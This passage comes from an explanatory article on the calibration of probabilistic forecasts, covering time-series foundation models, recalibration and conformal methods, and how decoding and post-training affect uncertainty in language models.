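But the highest forecasts are high partly because the model overestimated demand on those days. In the top fifth of days by forecast demand, about 15% of outcomes fall below the predicted 10% quantile, compared with about 6% in the bottom fifth. To avoid this, the model would have to move each forecast toward the long-run average, and move it further when its estimate is less reliable. The errors in the pollution and Seattle examples are larger than in this calculation, so estimation noise of this size can't fully account for them.

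Errors at different times of day can also cancel. For hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, the smallest Moirai model has a pooled error of only 0.008, but its coverage varies with the hour of day and is off by as much as 38 percentage points at some hours. Because the forecasts cover 48 hours, intervals that are too wide at some hours offset intervals that are too narrow at others. A low pooled error therefore doesn't mean the intervals are reliable for a commuter who always travels at eight in the morning.

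These differences between steps grow with forecast length. On 21 dataset configurations with tasks of several lengths, the horizon-wise error rose from 0.073 for forecasts of about 49 steps to 0.144 for about 737 steps. Michael and colleagues report a sharper decline in calibration on the Romanian junction data, where coverage of the 80% intervals fell to 7% for TimesFM and 24% for Moirai 2.0 at 1,800 steps. But their data split leaves room for only two test forecasts of that length in a series of 7,478 seconds.

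### When traffic breaks down

In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested Chronos-T5, Chronos-Bolt and an older Moirai model on traffic just before a jam forms or clears, when drivers most need a forecast. They used speeds that sensors recorded every five minutes on frequently congested stretches of freeway in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Each model received 14 hours of past speeds and predicted up to an hour ahead.

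The researchers called a period free-flowing if every speed in it was above 55 miles per hour, congested if every speed was below 25, and a transition otherwise. In free-flowing traffic, the 90% intervals had close to the right coverage. The table gives their coverage during transitions for forecasts an hour ahead. The last row is a simple lookup that samples from past speeds that followed similar ones at the same sensor.

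| Forecaster | Los Angeles | Bay Area |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-T5 | 68% | 65% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 69% | 55% |
| Moirai | 80% | 72% |
| Historical lookup | 82% | 82% |

The rarer transitions are, the more an average hides this. Wang and colleagues report errors for each kind of traffic and overall. Since the overall error must be a weighted average of the others, these figures imply that transitions make up a little under a fifth of the Bay Area cases. If Chronos-Bolt's coverage were 90% in the other Bay Area cases, its overall coverage there would be about 84%, which looks like a mild shortfall. The same calculation puts transitions at about half of the Los Angeles cases, so a check of overall coverage there should have revealed a serious problem.

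Wang and colleagues attribute the low coverage to the shape of the forecasts. At a single congestion-prone sensor, speeds cluster around 18 and 65 miles per hour and are seldom between 30 and 40. During transitions, the models predict a single peak between these clusters, much like a squared-error forecast at the fork in the road. Chronos-T5 predicts bins and the older Moirai predicts a mixture, so both can represent two peaks. Evidently, that capacity doesn't guarantee that a pretrained model will predict two peaks on unfamiliar data. The intervals must also be too narrow, because an interval wide enough to include both clusters would have good coverage whatever the shape of the forecast.

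The 90% target has a more basic problem. Wang and colleagues sort cases by what the traffic did after the forecast, and even a perfect forecast can have low coverage in cases selected this way. Suppose traffic collapses on 4% of mornings, and nothing distinguishes those mornings in advance. A perfect interval from the 5% to the 95% quantile then contains 90% of all outcomes but none of the collapses. The same selection effect makes ideal weather forecasts appear to underpredict records.

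The historical lookup gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It uses the actual frequencies of past speeds, including both peaks, and still covers only 82% of transitions. That makes 82% a more reasonable benchmark than 90%, though an imperfect one, because the lookup's only input is the latest speed. All six foundation model results fall below 82%, by 1 to 27 points. Most of Chronos-Bolt's shortfall in the Bay Area therefore seems to reflect miscalibration, while Moirai's in Los Angeles may not. The Seattle example is stronger evidence of miscalibration because it groups forecasts by the model's prediction, which a user knows in advance.

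In Los Angeles, the lookup had better coverage but was much less accurate, with an average error of 12.9 miles per hour, compared with about 6 for the foundation models. In the Bay Area, its coverage was also better, and its average error was close to theirs, at 3.11 compared with 3.04 to 3.09. During transitions, every method was off by roughly 10 miles per hour in both places, because none could predict the direction of the change.

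Changing conditions also matter outside traffic. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) tracks three foundation models on daily bicycle rentals and finds much larger errors in summer, when demand peaks.

### Full coverage from useless intervals

A forecaster can also reach or exceed the stated coverage by making its intervals extremely wide. The survey by Besher and colleagues gives several examples from a comparison of 17 methods on monthly airline passengers, hourly road use in San Francisco and daily COVID-19 cases in Belgian provinces.

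The survey also reports the Winkler score, a proper score for intervals. For a 95% interval, the score is the width of the interval plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome misses it, and lower is better. If an interval contains every outcome, its average score is simply its average width. The table shows some of the results:

| Method and data | Coverage | Winkler score | Absolute error | CRPS |
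|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5, passengers | 92% | 126 | 24.2 | 15.5 |
| K2VAE, passengers | 100% | 826 | 18.0 | 46.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, passengers | 33% | 1,554 | 65.9 | 56.4 |
| Chronos-2, COVID-19 | 98% | 447 | 61.4 | 44.3 |
| GpGp, COVID-19 | 100% | 7,381 | 118.5 | 499.1 |

K2VAE, a forecaster based on a variational autoencoder, had the most accurate point predictions of monthly airline passenger numbers, but its prediction intervals were 826 thousand passengers wide on average. The highest monthly total in the series is 622 thousand, so an interval from zero to that total would be narrower and would still cover every month, without needing a model.

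GpGp, which predicts each province's cases from their correlation with cases at other places and times, did even worse. The CRPS of a point prediction is its absolute error, so GpGp's point predictions alone would have scored 118.5, much better than the 499.1 its full distributions scored. K2VAE's point predictions would also have scored better than its distributions, whose CRPS was more than twice the absolute error. For TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2, the distributions scored better than the point predictions.

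Monte Carlo dropout failed in the opposite direction, covering 33% of outcomes for passengers and 27% for COVID-19, although it covered 91% for road use. These differences reflect how the methods were tested as much as the methods themselves. Besher and colleagues trained each model once, with default settings, and tested it on a single period at the end of each dataset. They describe the results as illustrative and warn against treating them as a general ranking.

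In the 12-month test on airline passengers, TimesFM-2.5's coverage of 91.67%, which the survey calls near-nominal, means that 11 of the 12 outcomes fell inside the intervals. If the months were independent, that result would be compatible with a true coverage between about 62% and almost 100%, and a method with a true coverage of 80% would capture at least 11 outcomes more than a quarter of the time. The Belgian test has 330 outcomes, but they come from 11 neighboring provinces in the same 30 days, so one unexpected wave of infections could push most of them outside their intervals at once.

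## Can intervals be corrected after training?

A user can correct a forecasting model's intervals without retraining it, as long as their error is consistent. If its 80% intervals have contained only 60% of outcomes, for example, the user can work out from those forecasts and outcomes how much to widen the next intervals.

### Relabeling the quantiles

Suppose a shop's model predicts a bell curve for each day's demand, but 20% of past outcomes fell below its stated 10% quantile, so that quantile is too high. If 10% of past outcomes fell below the stated 2.5% quantile, the shop can report that value as its 10% quantile instead, without retraining the network. For a predicted curve with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, this lowers the reported 10% quantile from 27 to 20.

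Isotonic recalibration corrects the quantiles at every level. It measures the share of past outcomes below each predicted quantile and fits a non-decreasing curve from the stated levels to these shares. If *g* is the inverse of this curve, the corrected quantile at level τ is the model's original quantile at level *g*(τ). In the shop's case, *g*(10%) = 2.5%.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* tested this correction on 14 models and 42 dataset configurations. For most datasets, the researchers fitted the map on the earliest 20% of the forecasts and evaluated it on the later ones. On daily traffic speeds in Seattle, the 90% intervals of Chronos-2 covered 77% of the later outcomes before the correction and 91% after. The corrected intervals ran from the model's original 2.1% quantile to its original 97.5% quantile.

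Averaged over models and datasets, the pooled error, which lets errors at different future steps cancel, fell by 37%. The horizon-wise error, which is measured separately at each step, fell by 19%, and the quantile-conditioned error, which also separates high forecasts from low ones, fell by 15%. The models with the worst calibration improved the most. The pooled error fell by 51% to 62% for Chronos-T5, Sundial and TimesFM, compared with 9% to 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models. But the horizon-wise error improved in only 62% of model-dataset combinations, so a user can't assume that the correction will help with a particular series.

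Three other recalibration methods gave similar results, because they estimate the same curve. They differ mainly in the tails, where there are few outcomes to learn from. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve with two parameters, did best in the tails.

### One map for every step

The gap between the horizon-wise and pooled errors grew by 24% after isotonic recalibration. This gap can grow even when both errors shrink. Suppose 84% of outcomes fall below the stated 90% quantile on the first day of a forecast and 76% on the second. The horizon-wise and pooled errors are then both 10 percentage points, so the gap is zero. If recalibration raises the shares to 94% and 86%, the pooled error falls to zero and the horizon-wise error falls to 4 points, so the gap grows to 4 points.

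The remaining 4 points are hard to remove because the same map applies to every step. The study proves that no single map can reduce the horizon-wise error below half of the original gap. At each level, the map picks one replacement quantile for all steps. A higher quantile can't help the steps where too many outcomes already fall below the stated one, and a lower quantile can't help the steps where too few do. Either way, the error in one of these groups doesn't shrink. Half of the gap is the error of whichever group has less, averaged over steps and levels.

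In the earlier two-day example, 98% of outcomes fell below the stated 90% quantile on the first day and 82% on the second. Using the model's 96.4% quantile instead brings the second day's share to 90% but raises the first day's to 99.8%. The average error falls from 8 points to 4.9, the lowest any single map can achieve in this example. A separate map for each step would avoid the problem, but each would be fitted to fewer past outcomes.

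Recalibration can even make real forecasts worse. For hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, where the smallest Moirai model's errors at different hours cancel out, it raised the horizon-wise error on later data from 0.105 to 0.117. It also did little for the air pollution forecasts whose 10% quantiles were too high at predicted peaks. A single recalibration map shifts high and low forecasts together, so the part of the error that depends on the predicted value fell only from 0.041 to 0.038.

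### An interval from ten past errors

Split conformal prediction turns any point forecast into an interval with a coverage guarantee. Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, describe the procedure. One part of the data trains the model, and a separate part, the calibration set, shows how large its errors are. Suppose the calibration set has ten days, and the sizes of the errors, in sandwiches and sorted, are

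1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 14, 22.

For an 80% interval, we add one to the number of errors (10 + 1 = 11), take 80% of that, which is 8.8, and round up to 9. The ninth smallest error is 14, so if the model predicts 40 sandwiches for tomorrow, the interval runs from 26 to 54.

Let α be the allowed miss rate, here 20%. The guarantee is

P(*Y* ∈ *C*) ≥ 1 − α,

where *Y* is tomorrow's demand and *C* is the interval. It holds if the past errors and the new one are *exchangeable*, which means that reordering them wouldn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. The guarantee doesn't require a bell curve, or even a good model, since a bad model simply gets wide intervals.

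We can prove this by counting ranks. If tomorrow's error and the ten past errors are exchangeable and there are no ties, tomorrow's error is equally likely to have any rank from one to eleven. It is no larger than the ninth smallest past error exactly when its rank is nine or lower, which has a probability of 9/11, or 82%. Without the "plus one", the rule would choose the eighth smallest error, 11, and the coverage would be only 8/11, or 73%. A 95% interval would require the eleventh smallest of ten past errors, which doesn't exist, so the interval has to be infinitely wide. A finite 95% interval requires at least 19 past errors.

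The 82% is an average over all the sets of ten errors the shop might have collected. If its ten days happened to be easy to predict, its intervals will be too narrow. If the errors are independent, the true coverage of an interval based on ten errors has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for one based on 1,000.

The interval also has the same width every day. Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction*, point out that this often makes intervals wider than necessary, because the method uses one threshold for both easy and hard cases. Conformalized quantile regression starts from a model's own intervals instead. For each past day, it records how far the outcome fell outside the interval or, if it fell inside, its distance from the nearest end as a negative number. It then takes the same quantile of these scores and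 moves both ends of every new interval outward by that amount, or inward if the amount is negative. Wide intervals stay wider than narrow ones, but all get the same adjustment, even if the model was more wrong on some kinds of days than on others.

### When the order matters

Errors in a time series usually aren't exchangeable. Stocker and colleagues give the example of a website whose traffic triples permanently on December 1 after the site appears in a popular video. A model calibrated on January to November will predict far too little traffic in December, and its past errors don't show how large the new ones will be.

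Switches between calm and turbulent periods can make an interval's coverage wrong even when the model's average prediction is right. If past errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the 80% interval extends 12.8 on either side of the prediction. When the standard deviation doubles, that interval covers only 48% of outcomes. Calibrating on an equal mix of calm and turbulent days would widen it to 19 on either side. Coverage would then average 80%, with 94% on calm days and 66% on turbulent ones.

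Dependence between neighboring days alone does less damage. Stocker and colleagues prove that if the process stays the same over time and its dependence on the past fades quickly, split conformal intervals fall only slightly short of the stated coverage. This may explain a result in Sabashvili's *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), where a multi-step version of split conformal prediction met the 90% target with the most efficient intervals in a benchmark on monthly sales. The benchmark also included methods designed for changing data.

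Change over time also limits relabeling. In the study of foundation models, isotonic recalibration reduced pooled error by 37% when the earliest forecasts were used for calibration and by 67% when the calibration forecasts were chosen at random. A forecaster in daily use has no calibration data from the future, so 37% is the more realistic figure.

### Adjusting after every outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, deal with change by adjusting the miss rate used to build the intervals. Let α be the target miss rate and α<sub>t</sub> the rate used on day *t*. After each outcome, the method sets

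α<sub>t+1</sub> = α<sub>t</sub> + γ(α − err<sub>t</sub>),

where err<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. The step size γ controls how fast the method reacts. With a target of 20% and γ = 0.05, a hit raises the rate by 1 point, which narrows the next interval, and a miss lowers it by 4 points, which widens the next one. If past errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, a hit, two misses and another hit have this effect:

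| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate used | 20% | 21% | 17% | 13% | 14% |
| Interval | ±12.8 | ±12.5 | ±13.7 | ±15.1 | ±14.8 |
| Outcome | inside | outside | outside | inside | – |

Four hits cancel one miss, so the rate settles only when about one outcome in five is a miss. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments, which makes every step ten times smaller. With a larger γ, the intervals adapt faster, but their width fluctuates more.

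The method's guarantee needs no assumption about the data. After *T* days, the observed miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α<sub>1</sub>, 1 − α<sub>1</sub>) + γ) / (γ*T*).

The proof relies on the fact that α<sub>t</sub> can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. When it falls below 0, the method gives an infinitely wide interval, which can't miss, so α<sub>t</sub> rises again. When it goes above 1, the interval is empty and always misses, so α<sub>t</sub> falls. The total change in α<sub>t</sub> over all updates equals γ times the difference between the expected and actual number of misses. Since the total change is limited, so is that difference.

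The bound shrinks slowly. With a target miss rate of 10% and γ = 0.005, it allows a deviation of 18 percentage points after 1,000 days and 1.8 points after 10,000 days, or 27 years. It also applies only to the average over time, so misses can cluster in the weeks when they do the most harm, as long as enough hits follow. Because the proof relies on infinitely wide intervals, the guarantee would hold even if the forecasts contained no information about the series.

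Coverage in practice can be much better than the bound. Gibbs and Candès used the adaptive method to produce 90% intervals for the volatility of stock prices, and measured coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days. On the four stocks they show, coverage varied no more than it would if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. With a fixed miss rate, coverage strayed far from 90%, and the intervals for the mortgage company Fannie Mae failed during the 2008 financial crisis. They picked these four from 12 stocks because the fixed method clearly failed on them, so the comparison exaggerates the typical benefit. However, they report that the adaptive method did well on all 12.

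### Errors from similar situations

A correction can also use only recent errors. In *Can Foundation Models Manage Risk?*, Jheng, Tak and colleagues (2026) predicted value-at-risk, the threshold that daily losses should exceed on only 1% or 2.5% of days, for stock indexes and currencies in five Central and Eastern European countries. Each day they shifted the model's forecast by the matching quantile of its errors over the last 250 trading days. Bank regulators grade such forecasts by how often losses exceed them, and green is the best grade. The correction raised the share of green grades for Chronos-2 from 90% to 96.7%.

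That is a difference of one case in fifteen, and the grade penalizes a limit only when losses exceed it too often, so an overcautious forecast would also earn green. At the 1% level, the correction depends on only the two or three worst errors of the past year. Jheng and colleagues add that the correction provides no new predictive information, so if the model's forecasts were uninformative, the result would be little more than a summary of recent returns.

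*RareCP* (Heurich, Granz and Landgraf, 2026) chooses errors by similarity instead of age. For each new forecast, several small networks compare the recent history with past situations, and each retrieves the errors from the most similar ones. Another network weights each set of errors. The interval runs between a low and a high quantile of the weighted errors, so it can be lopsided, and narrow in calm periods but wide in turbulent ones. RareCP also adjusts its miss rate by the adaptive rule described above.

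Heurich and colleagues tested RareCP on datasets from the GIFT-Eval benchmark, predicting one step ahead with 80% intervals. They report that it kept its coverage and achieved better Winkler scores than recent conformal methods and the foundation models' own uncertainty estimates. Elsewhere they call it only "competitive" with the best models' own intervals, which suggests that the gain over those is modest. Retrieving fewer errors gives a closer match to the current situation but makes the estimated quantiles noisier. The method's theory assumes that the networks learn similarity on different data from the errors they retrieve. In the experiments, Heurich and colleagues used the same data for both, because splitting it would have left too little for each.

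### A model of the changing variance

*Improving Conditional Coverage in Time-Series Foundation Models via Direct Volatility Modeling*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, found that the intervals of several foundation models also covered too few outcomes in volatile periods, even though their average coverage was close to the stated level. It compared two corrections on four real datasets: adaptive conformal prediction and a GARCH model, which predicts how variance changes over time. The GARCH correction gave markedly better calibration across different conditions.

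GARCH models come from econometrics. For a forecaster, one can divide each error by the standard deviation that the forecaster predicted, to get a scaled error *e*<sub>t</sub>, and then predict the scale *s*<sub>t</sub> of the next one:

*s*<sub>t</sub>² = ω + *a* *e*<sub>t−1</sub>² + *b* *s*<sub>t−1</sub>².

The numbers ω, *a* and *b* are estimated from past errors, and the correction multiplies the width of the next interval by *s*<sub>t</sub>. Suppose ω = 0.1, *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.7 and the scale has been 1. An error three times the predicted standard deviation raises *s*² to 0.1 + 1.8 + 0.7 = 2.6, so the next interval is 61% wider. If the next error is ordinary in size, the interval after that is still 46% wider than normal.

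Adaptive conformal inference reacts only to whether the outcome was inside the interval, so an outcome just outside has the same effect as one far outside. With an 80% target and γ = 0.005, either miss widens the next interval by about 1% if past errors follow a bell curve. Quantile tracking, another conformal method, moves the width itself by a fixed amount after each hit or miss. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* proves that after a sufficiently large jump in volatility, and under some conditions on the fitted model, the next GARCH interval is closer to the ideal width than the next quantile tracking interval.

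The same paper tested the GARCH correction on Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM, using bicycle rentals, electricity demand, air pollution and the flow of the Colorado River. Its measure of local error is the typical gap between 80% and the coverage in each run of 100 consecutive forecasts. Even perfect intervals would have a local error of about 4 points if misses were independent. These are the results for Chronos on the river, 9 to 16 steps ahead:

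| Intervals | Average coverage | Local error, in points | Median width, cubic feet per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 70% | 14.7 | 1,952 |
| Adaptive conformal | 80% | 21.0 | 3,321 |
| GARCH correction | 79% | 11.6 | 2,185 |

Adaptive conformal inference corrected average coverage but made local coverage less stable. Local coverage typically missed the 80% target by 21 points. Since it can't exceed the target by more than 20 points, fewer than 60% of outcomes fell inside the intervals in some stretches. The GARCH correction achieved almost the same average coverage with much narrower intervals and a smaller local coverage error.

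The river result is typical. In all 36 combinations of dataset, model and range of steps, adaptive conformal inference had a larger local error than the uncorrected intervals. The GARCH correction had the smallest local error of all the methods in 34. The paper's text ranks SPCI first among the conformal alternatives, but quantile tracking does better in the paper's table. Even quantile tracking beat the uncorrected intervals in only one combination. A likely reason the conformal methods generally did worse than the uncorrected intervals is that a foundation model's own intervals already widen and narrow with conditions. A conformal method that starts from the point forecast's errors discards this information and has to relearn it slowly.

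GARCH also has weaknesses. Its forecasts soon return to the long-run variance, so the correction fades at longer horizons. It also assumes a shape for the errors, which matters most in the tails. For 95% intervals on the river series, adaptive conformal inference became competitive at longer horizons. The results cover only four series, but *conformalForecast* (2026), which presents software for conformal forecasting, also found that average coverage was close to the target while coverage over shorter periods varied by method and horizon.

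### Resampling scaled errors

The methods so far return intervals or quantiles, whereas *ProbRes* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses a model of changing variance to generate whole future paths from a point forecaster. It first trains a network to predict the mean, then trains a second network on the logarithms of the first network's squared errors to predict how large the next error is likely to be. It then divides each past error by its predicted size to get a collection of scaled errors.

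To simulate a path, the program draws a scaled error at random, multiplies it by the predicted error size for the next step, and adds the result to the predicted mean. If the shop's networks predict a mean of 40 and an error size of 10, a scaled error of 1.5 gives 55 sandwiches. The program then feeds this value and its error back into the networks to predict the following step, so a large error on one simulated day makes large errors more likely on the next. When simulating several related series, it draws all their errors from the same past moment, which preserves the links between the series.

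The theory assumes that scaled errors are independent and follow the same distribution, which can have any shape. It also assumes that the two networks learn the true mean and the true error size. If the largest scaled errors still cluster in time, random draws will break up the clusters.

ProbRes had the best or joint-best CRPS in all nine combinations of three real datasets and three forecasting networks, and the smallest coverage error for 90% intervals in seven. The comparison included networks trained on quantiles, conformalized quantile regression, and a bootstrap, which forecasts by resampling past errors but doesn't model changing variance. With PatchTST on exchange rates, the coverage error was 0.035 for ProbRes, 0.060 for conformalized quantile regression and 0.365 for the bootstrap. On a stock index, though, the bootstrap had better coverage than ProbRes with two of the three networks.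 So scaling the errors doesn't always improve coverage, even in finance, the field Wang and colleagues designed the method for.

### Whole weeks and unfamiliar days

A weekly plan also depends on how demand varies together across days, and relabeling or conformal correction of each day's intervals does not estimate this. A shop that only needs the weekly total can apply split conformal prediction to its past errors in weekly totals. However, this gives it only 52 errors per year, and every other quantity it needs requires a separate calibration. ProbRes estimates the joint distribution, but its accuracy depends on its networks and its assumption about scaled errors.

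Average coverage also doesn't guarantee the coverage on a particular day. The GARCH correction and RareCP come closer to doing so by using recent or similar errors, but both need relevant past errors. When a shop opens on a Sunday for the first time, there are no Sunday errors to use, so any of these methods would base the interval on other days of the week. The interval's stated 80% could then be far from the true probability.

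## Do language models, which output probabilities at every step, avoid the problem?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts them one at a time. Its output head gives every possible token a probability, as Chronos-T5's does for bins. Pretraining minimizes the cross-entropy of the next token, a proper score, on a huge collection of text. The model has a predictive distribution by construction, and multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text. But a user normally sees only one text, and the rule for choosing it can discard the rest of the distribution.

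### From probabilities to one sentence

The simplest rule, greedy decoding, takes the likeliest token at every step. This turns the model back into a point predictor. Suppose a model writes two-word weather forecasts, and its first word is "light" with a probability of 60% and "heavy" with a probability of 40%:

| Forecast | light rain | light snow | light wind | heavy rain | heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
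| Second word, given the first | 40% | 30% | 30% | 90% | 10% |
| Whole forecast | 24% | 18% | 18% | 36% | 4% |

Greedy decoding and a search for the most probable forecast both leave out most of the distribution. Greedy decoding returns "light rain", although "heavy rain" is one and a half times as probable. The search would return "heavy rain", but a reader would then not learn that the model gives a 60% probability to something light.

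Even the most probable output is very unlikely when the text is long. If the likeliest token has a probability of 90% at each of 50 steps, the sentence made of those tokens has a probability of about 0.5%. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, found that the most probable translation had so little probability that it was essentially arbitrary. The distributions learned by translation models matched various statistics of real translations well, but the output of beam search, a common way of looking for the most probable sentence, did not. They recommend using the whole distribution to choose a translation, for example by picking the one that agrees best, on average, with translations sampled from the model.

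Sampling each token preserves the distribution, as it does in a rollout. Most software has a temperature setting, *T*, which raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a temperature near 0 gives greedy decoding. At a temperature of 2, probabilities of 99% and 1% become 91% and 9%. A single sampled answer still doesn't show how different the next one might be.

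### Wording and meaning

A model that answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" to the same question is uncertain only about the wording. Semantic entropy is meant to measure uncertainty about the answer itself. It is computed by sampling several answers, putting two in the same group if each implies the other, and taking the entropy over the groups.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a model asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets. It sometimes names KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. If seven of ten samples name the first and three the second, the semantic entropy is

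−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.88 bits.

If all ten answers are worded differently, the entropy of the wordings is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. This is true even if all ten mean "Paris", but their semantic entropy would then be zero.

Farquhar and colleagues originally tested whether wrong answers had higher semantic entropy than correct ones. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. Over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. The method is meant to detect wrong answers that change from one sample to the next. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time, which gives a semantic entropy of zero.

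Later tests have been less favorable. Many studies had judged answers by their word overlap with a reference answer, but *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that this method matches human judgments poorly. When a language model judged correctness instead, semantic entropy did better than most rival methods, with an average AUROC of 0.76 on a Llama model and 0.71 on a Mistral model. But simple measures based on answer length did about as well.

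*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC values of only 0.48 to 0.62 for standard semantic entropy on GPT-5.4 across seven benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, all the sampled answers fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions the model got wrong. The entropy is then zero and can't separate right answers from wrong ones, as *Semantic Energy* (2025) also points out.

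Some of this failure may come from the grouping. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers whose numerical representations were similar enough, instead of checking whether the answers implied each other. On financial summaries, a score that used the same similarities without grouping the answers reached 0.75, while standard semantic entropy reached 0.49, so the samples must have differed in ways the groups missed. Token probabilities also helped on several benchmarks, but no method was best on all of them, and the rankings are uncertain because each benchmark had only 30 to 200 questions.

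*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a case in which token probabilities failed and semantic entropy worked. A small Qwen model answered a multiple-choice question with "D" at a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. These results can't come from the same probabilities. If "D" had a probability above 99.9%, five samples would include three or more other answers less than once in a hundred million attempts. The sampling settings probably differed from those used to measure entropy, so the example is weak evidence against token probabilities.

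### Calibration before and after reward training

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are calibrated about meanings as well as tokens. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and treated the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, nearly all base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered directly. This was true even of models with fewer than a billion weights.

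Their explanation starts from the training loss. Suppose a model gives its favorite answer a 70% probability on each of a set of questions, but only 60% of those answers are right. If we group all other answers into one alternative, the model's average loss is 0.696 nats, and lowering the probability to 60% would reduce it to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. They conjecture that pretraining makes such adjustments if the model can predict, before it starts writing, which answers it is likely to give.

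Step-by-step reasoning often breaks that condition, because the model has to work through a problem before its answer becomes predictable. On grade-school mathematics, base models that reasoned were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up much less than 100% of the samples.

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on example responses, then on human preferences or on rewards for correct answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) as early evidence that this later training can harm calibration even when accuracy improves.

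A simple calculation shows why rewards can have this effect. Suppose answer A is right with a probability of 70% and answer B with a probability of 30%, and a correct answer earns one point. If the model gives A with probability *q* and B otherwise, its expected reward is

0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*,

which is highest at *q* = 1. The best policy is to answer A every time, so repeated samples suggest certainty about an answer that is wrong 30% of the time. Sampling in proportion to the true probabilities would earn only 0.58 points. Many training methods include a penalty for moving far from the earlier model, which weakens this pressure. Benchmarks that give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know" also reward guessing.

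Experiments support this reasoning. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and one trained further on example responses, both with cross-entropy, were better calibrated than a third trained on preferences. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming made models too confident in wrong answers. Their method, which separates the training objectives for accuracy and calibration, matched the accuracy of ordinary reward training and had the best calibration of the methods they tested.

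Other remedies change the reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method in which the model states its confidence along with its answer, and part of the reward comes from a proper scoring rule. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards correct samples for agreeing with the other samples for the same question, and incorrect samples for disagreeing with them. This method doesn't require the model to state its confidence.

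### Fewer different answers

Later training can also make a model's outputs more alike. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) lists a 2024 study of summaries in which training on human feedback helped the model with unfamiliar inputs but reduced the variety of its outputs. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss stage by stage in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published the intermediate versions. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they sampled 16 outputs at a temperature of 0.6 and measured how far apart the outputs were in meaning. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's diversity:

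| Version | Example responses | Preferences | Rewards | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons first | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Rewards only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In both of the first two versions, the biggest loss of diversity came from training on example responses, which uses a proper score. This is consistent with the Mistral result, because a proper score trains the model to match its new examples. The Think version's examples came from only two other models, so the distribution it learned to match was probably already narrow. The loss from rewards alone is small when averaged over many tasks, but on grade-school mathematics, the reward stage of the Instruct version removed 37% of the base model's diversity.

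Some of the lost variety was mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct outputs, 38% of the loss remained on a set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. A 2025 programming study listed in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* found that preference-trained models produced more varied working programs, mainly because more of their programs worked. In story writing, the effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet a language model used as a judge rated the new stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time. This training helps people who want one good story but makes it harder to see the range of possible stories.

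Claims about sameness can also be overstated. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reexamined a paper that had reported strong similarity in open-ended writing. Their analyses contradicted its main example, that metaphors about time fall into two clusters. The paper had also compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, and much of the measured similarity came from answering the same prompt. Some of the effect remained, and they don't claim to settle whether the phenomenon is real. They found that changing the prompt reliably increases diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how a model is used can't solve the problem alone, but the main change they tested was switching off the model's reasoning.

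### The spread of human answers

Surveys let researchers compare a model's distribution with real variability, because many people answer the same question. Researchers have begun to use language models as simulated respondents, giving the model a description of a person, or persona, and asking it to answer as that person would. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared such answers with those of the actual people in four datasets. They put all answers on a 0–100 scale and, for each question, divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the human answers. The last column shows how much of the variation between people the model's answers explain after each question's average is removed.

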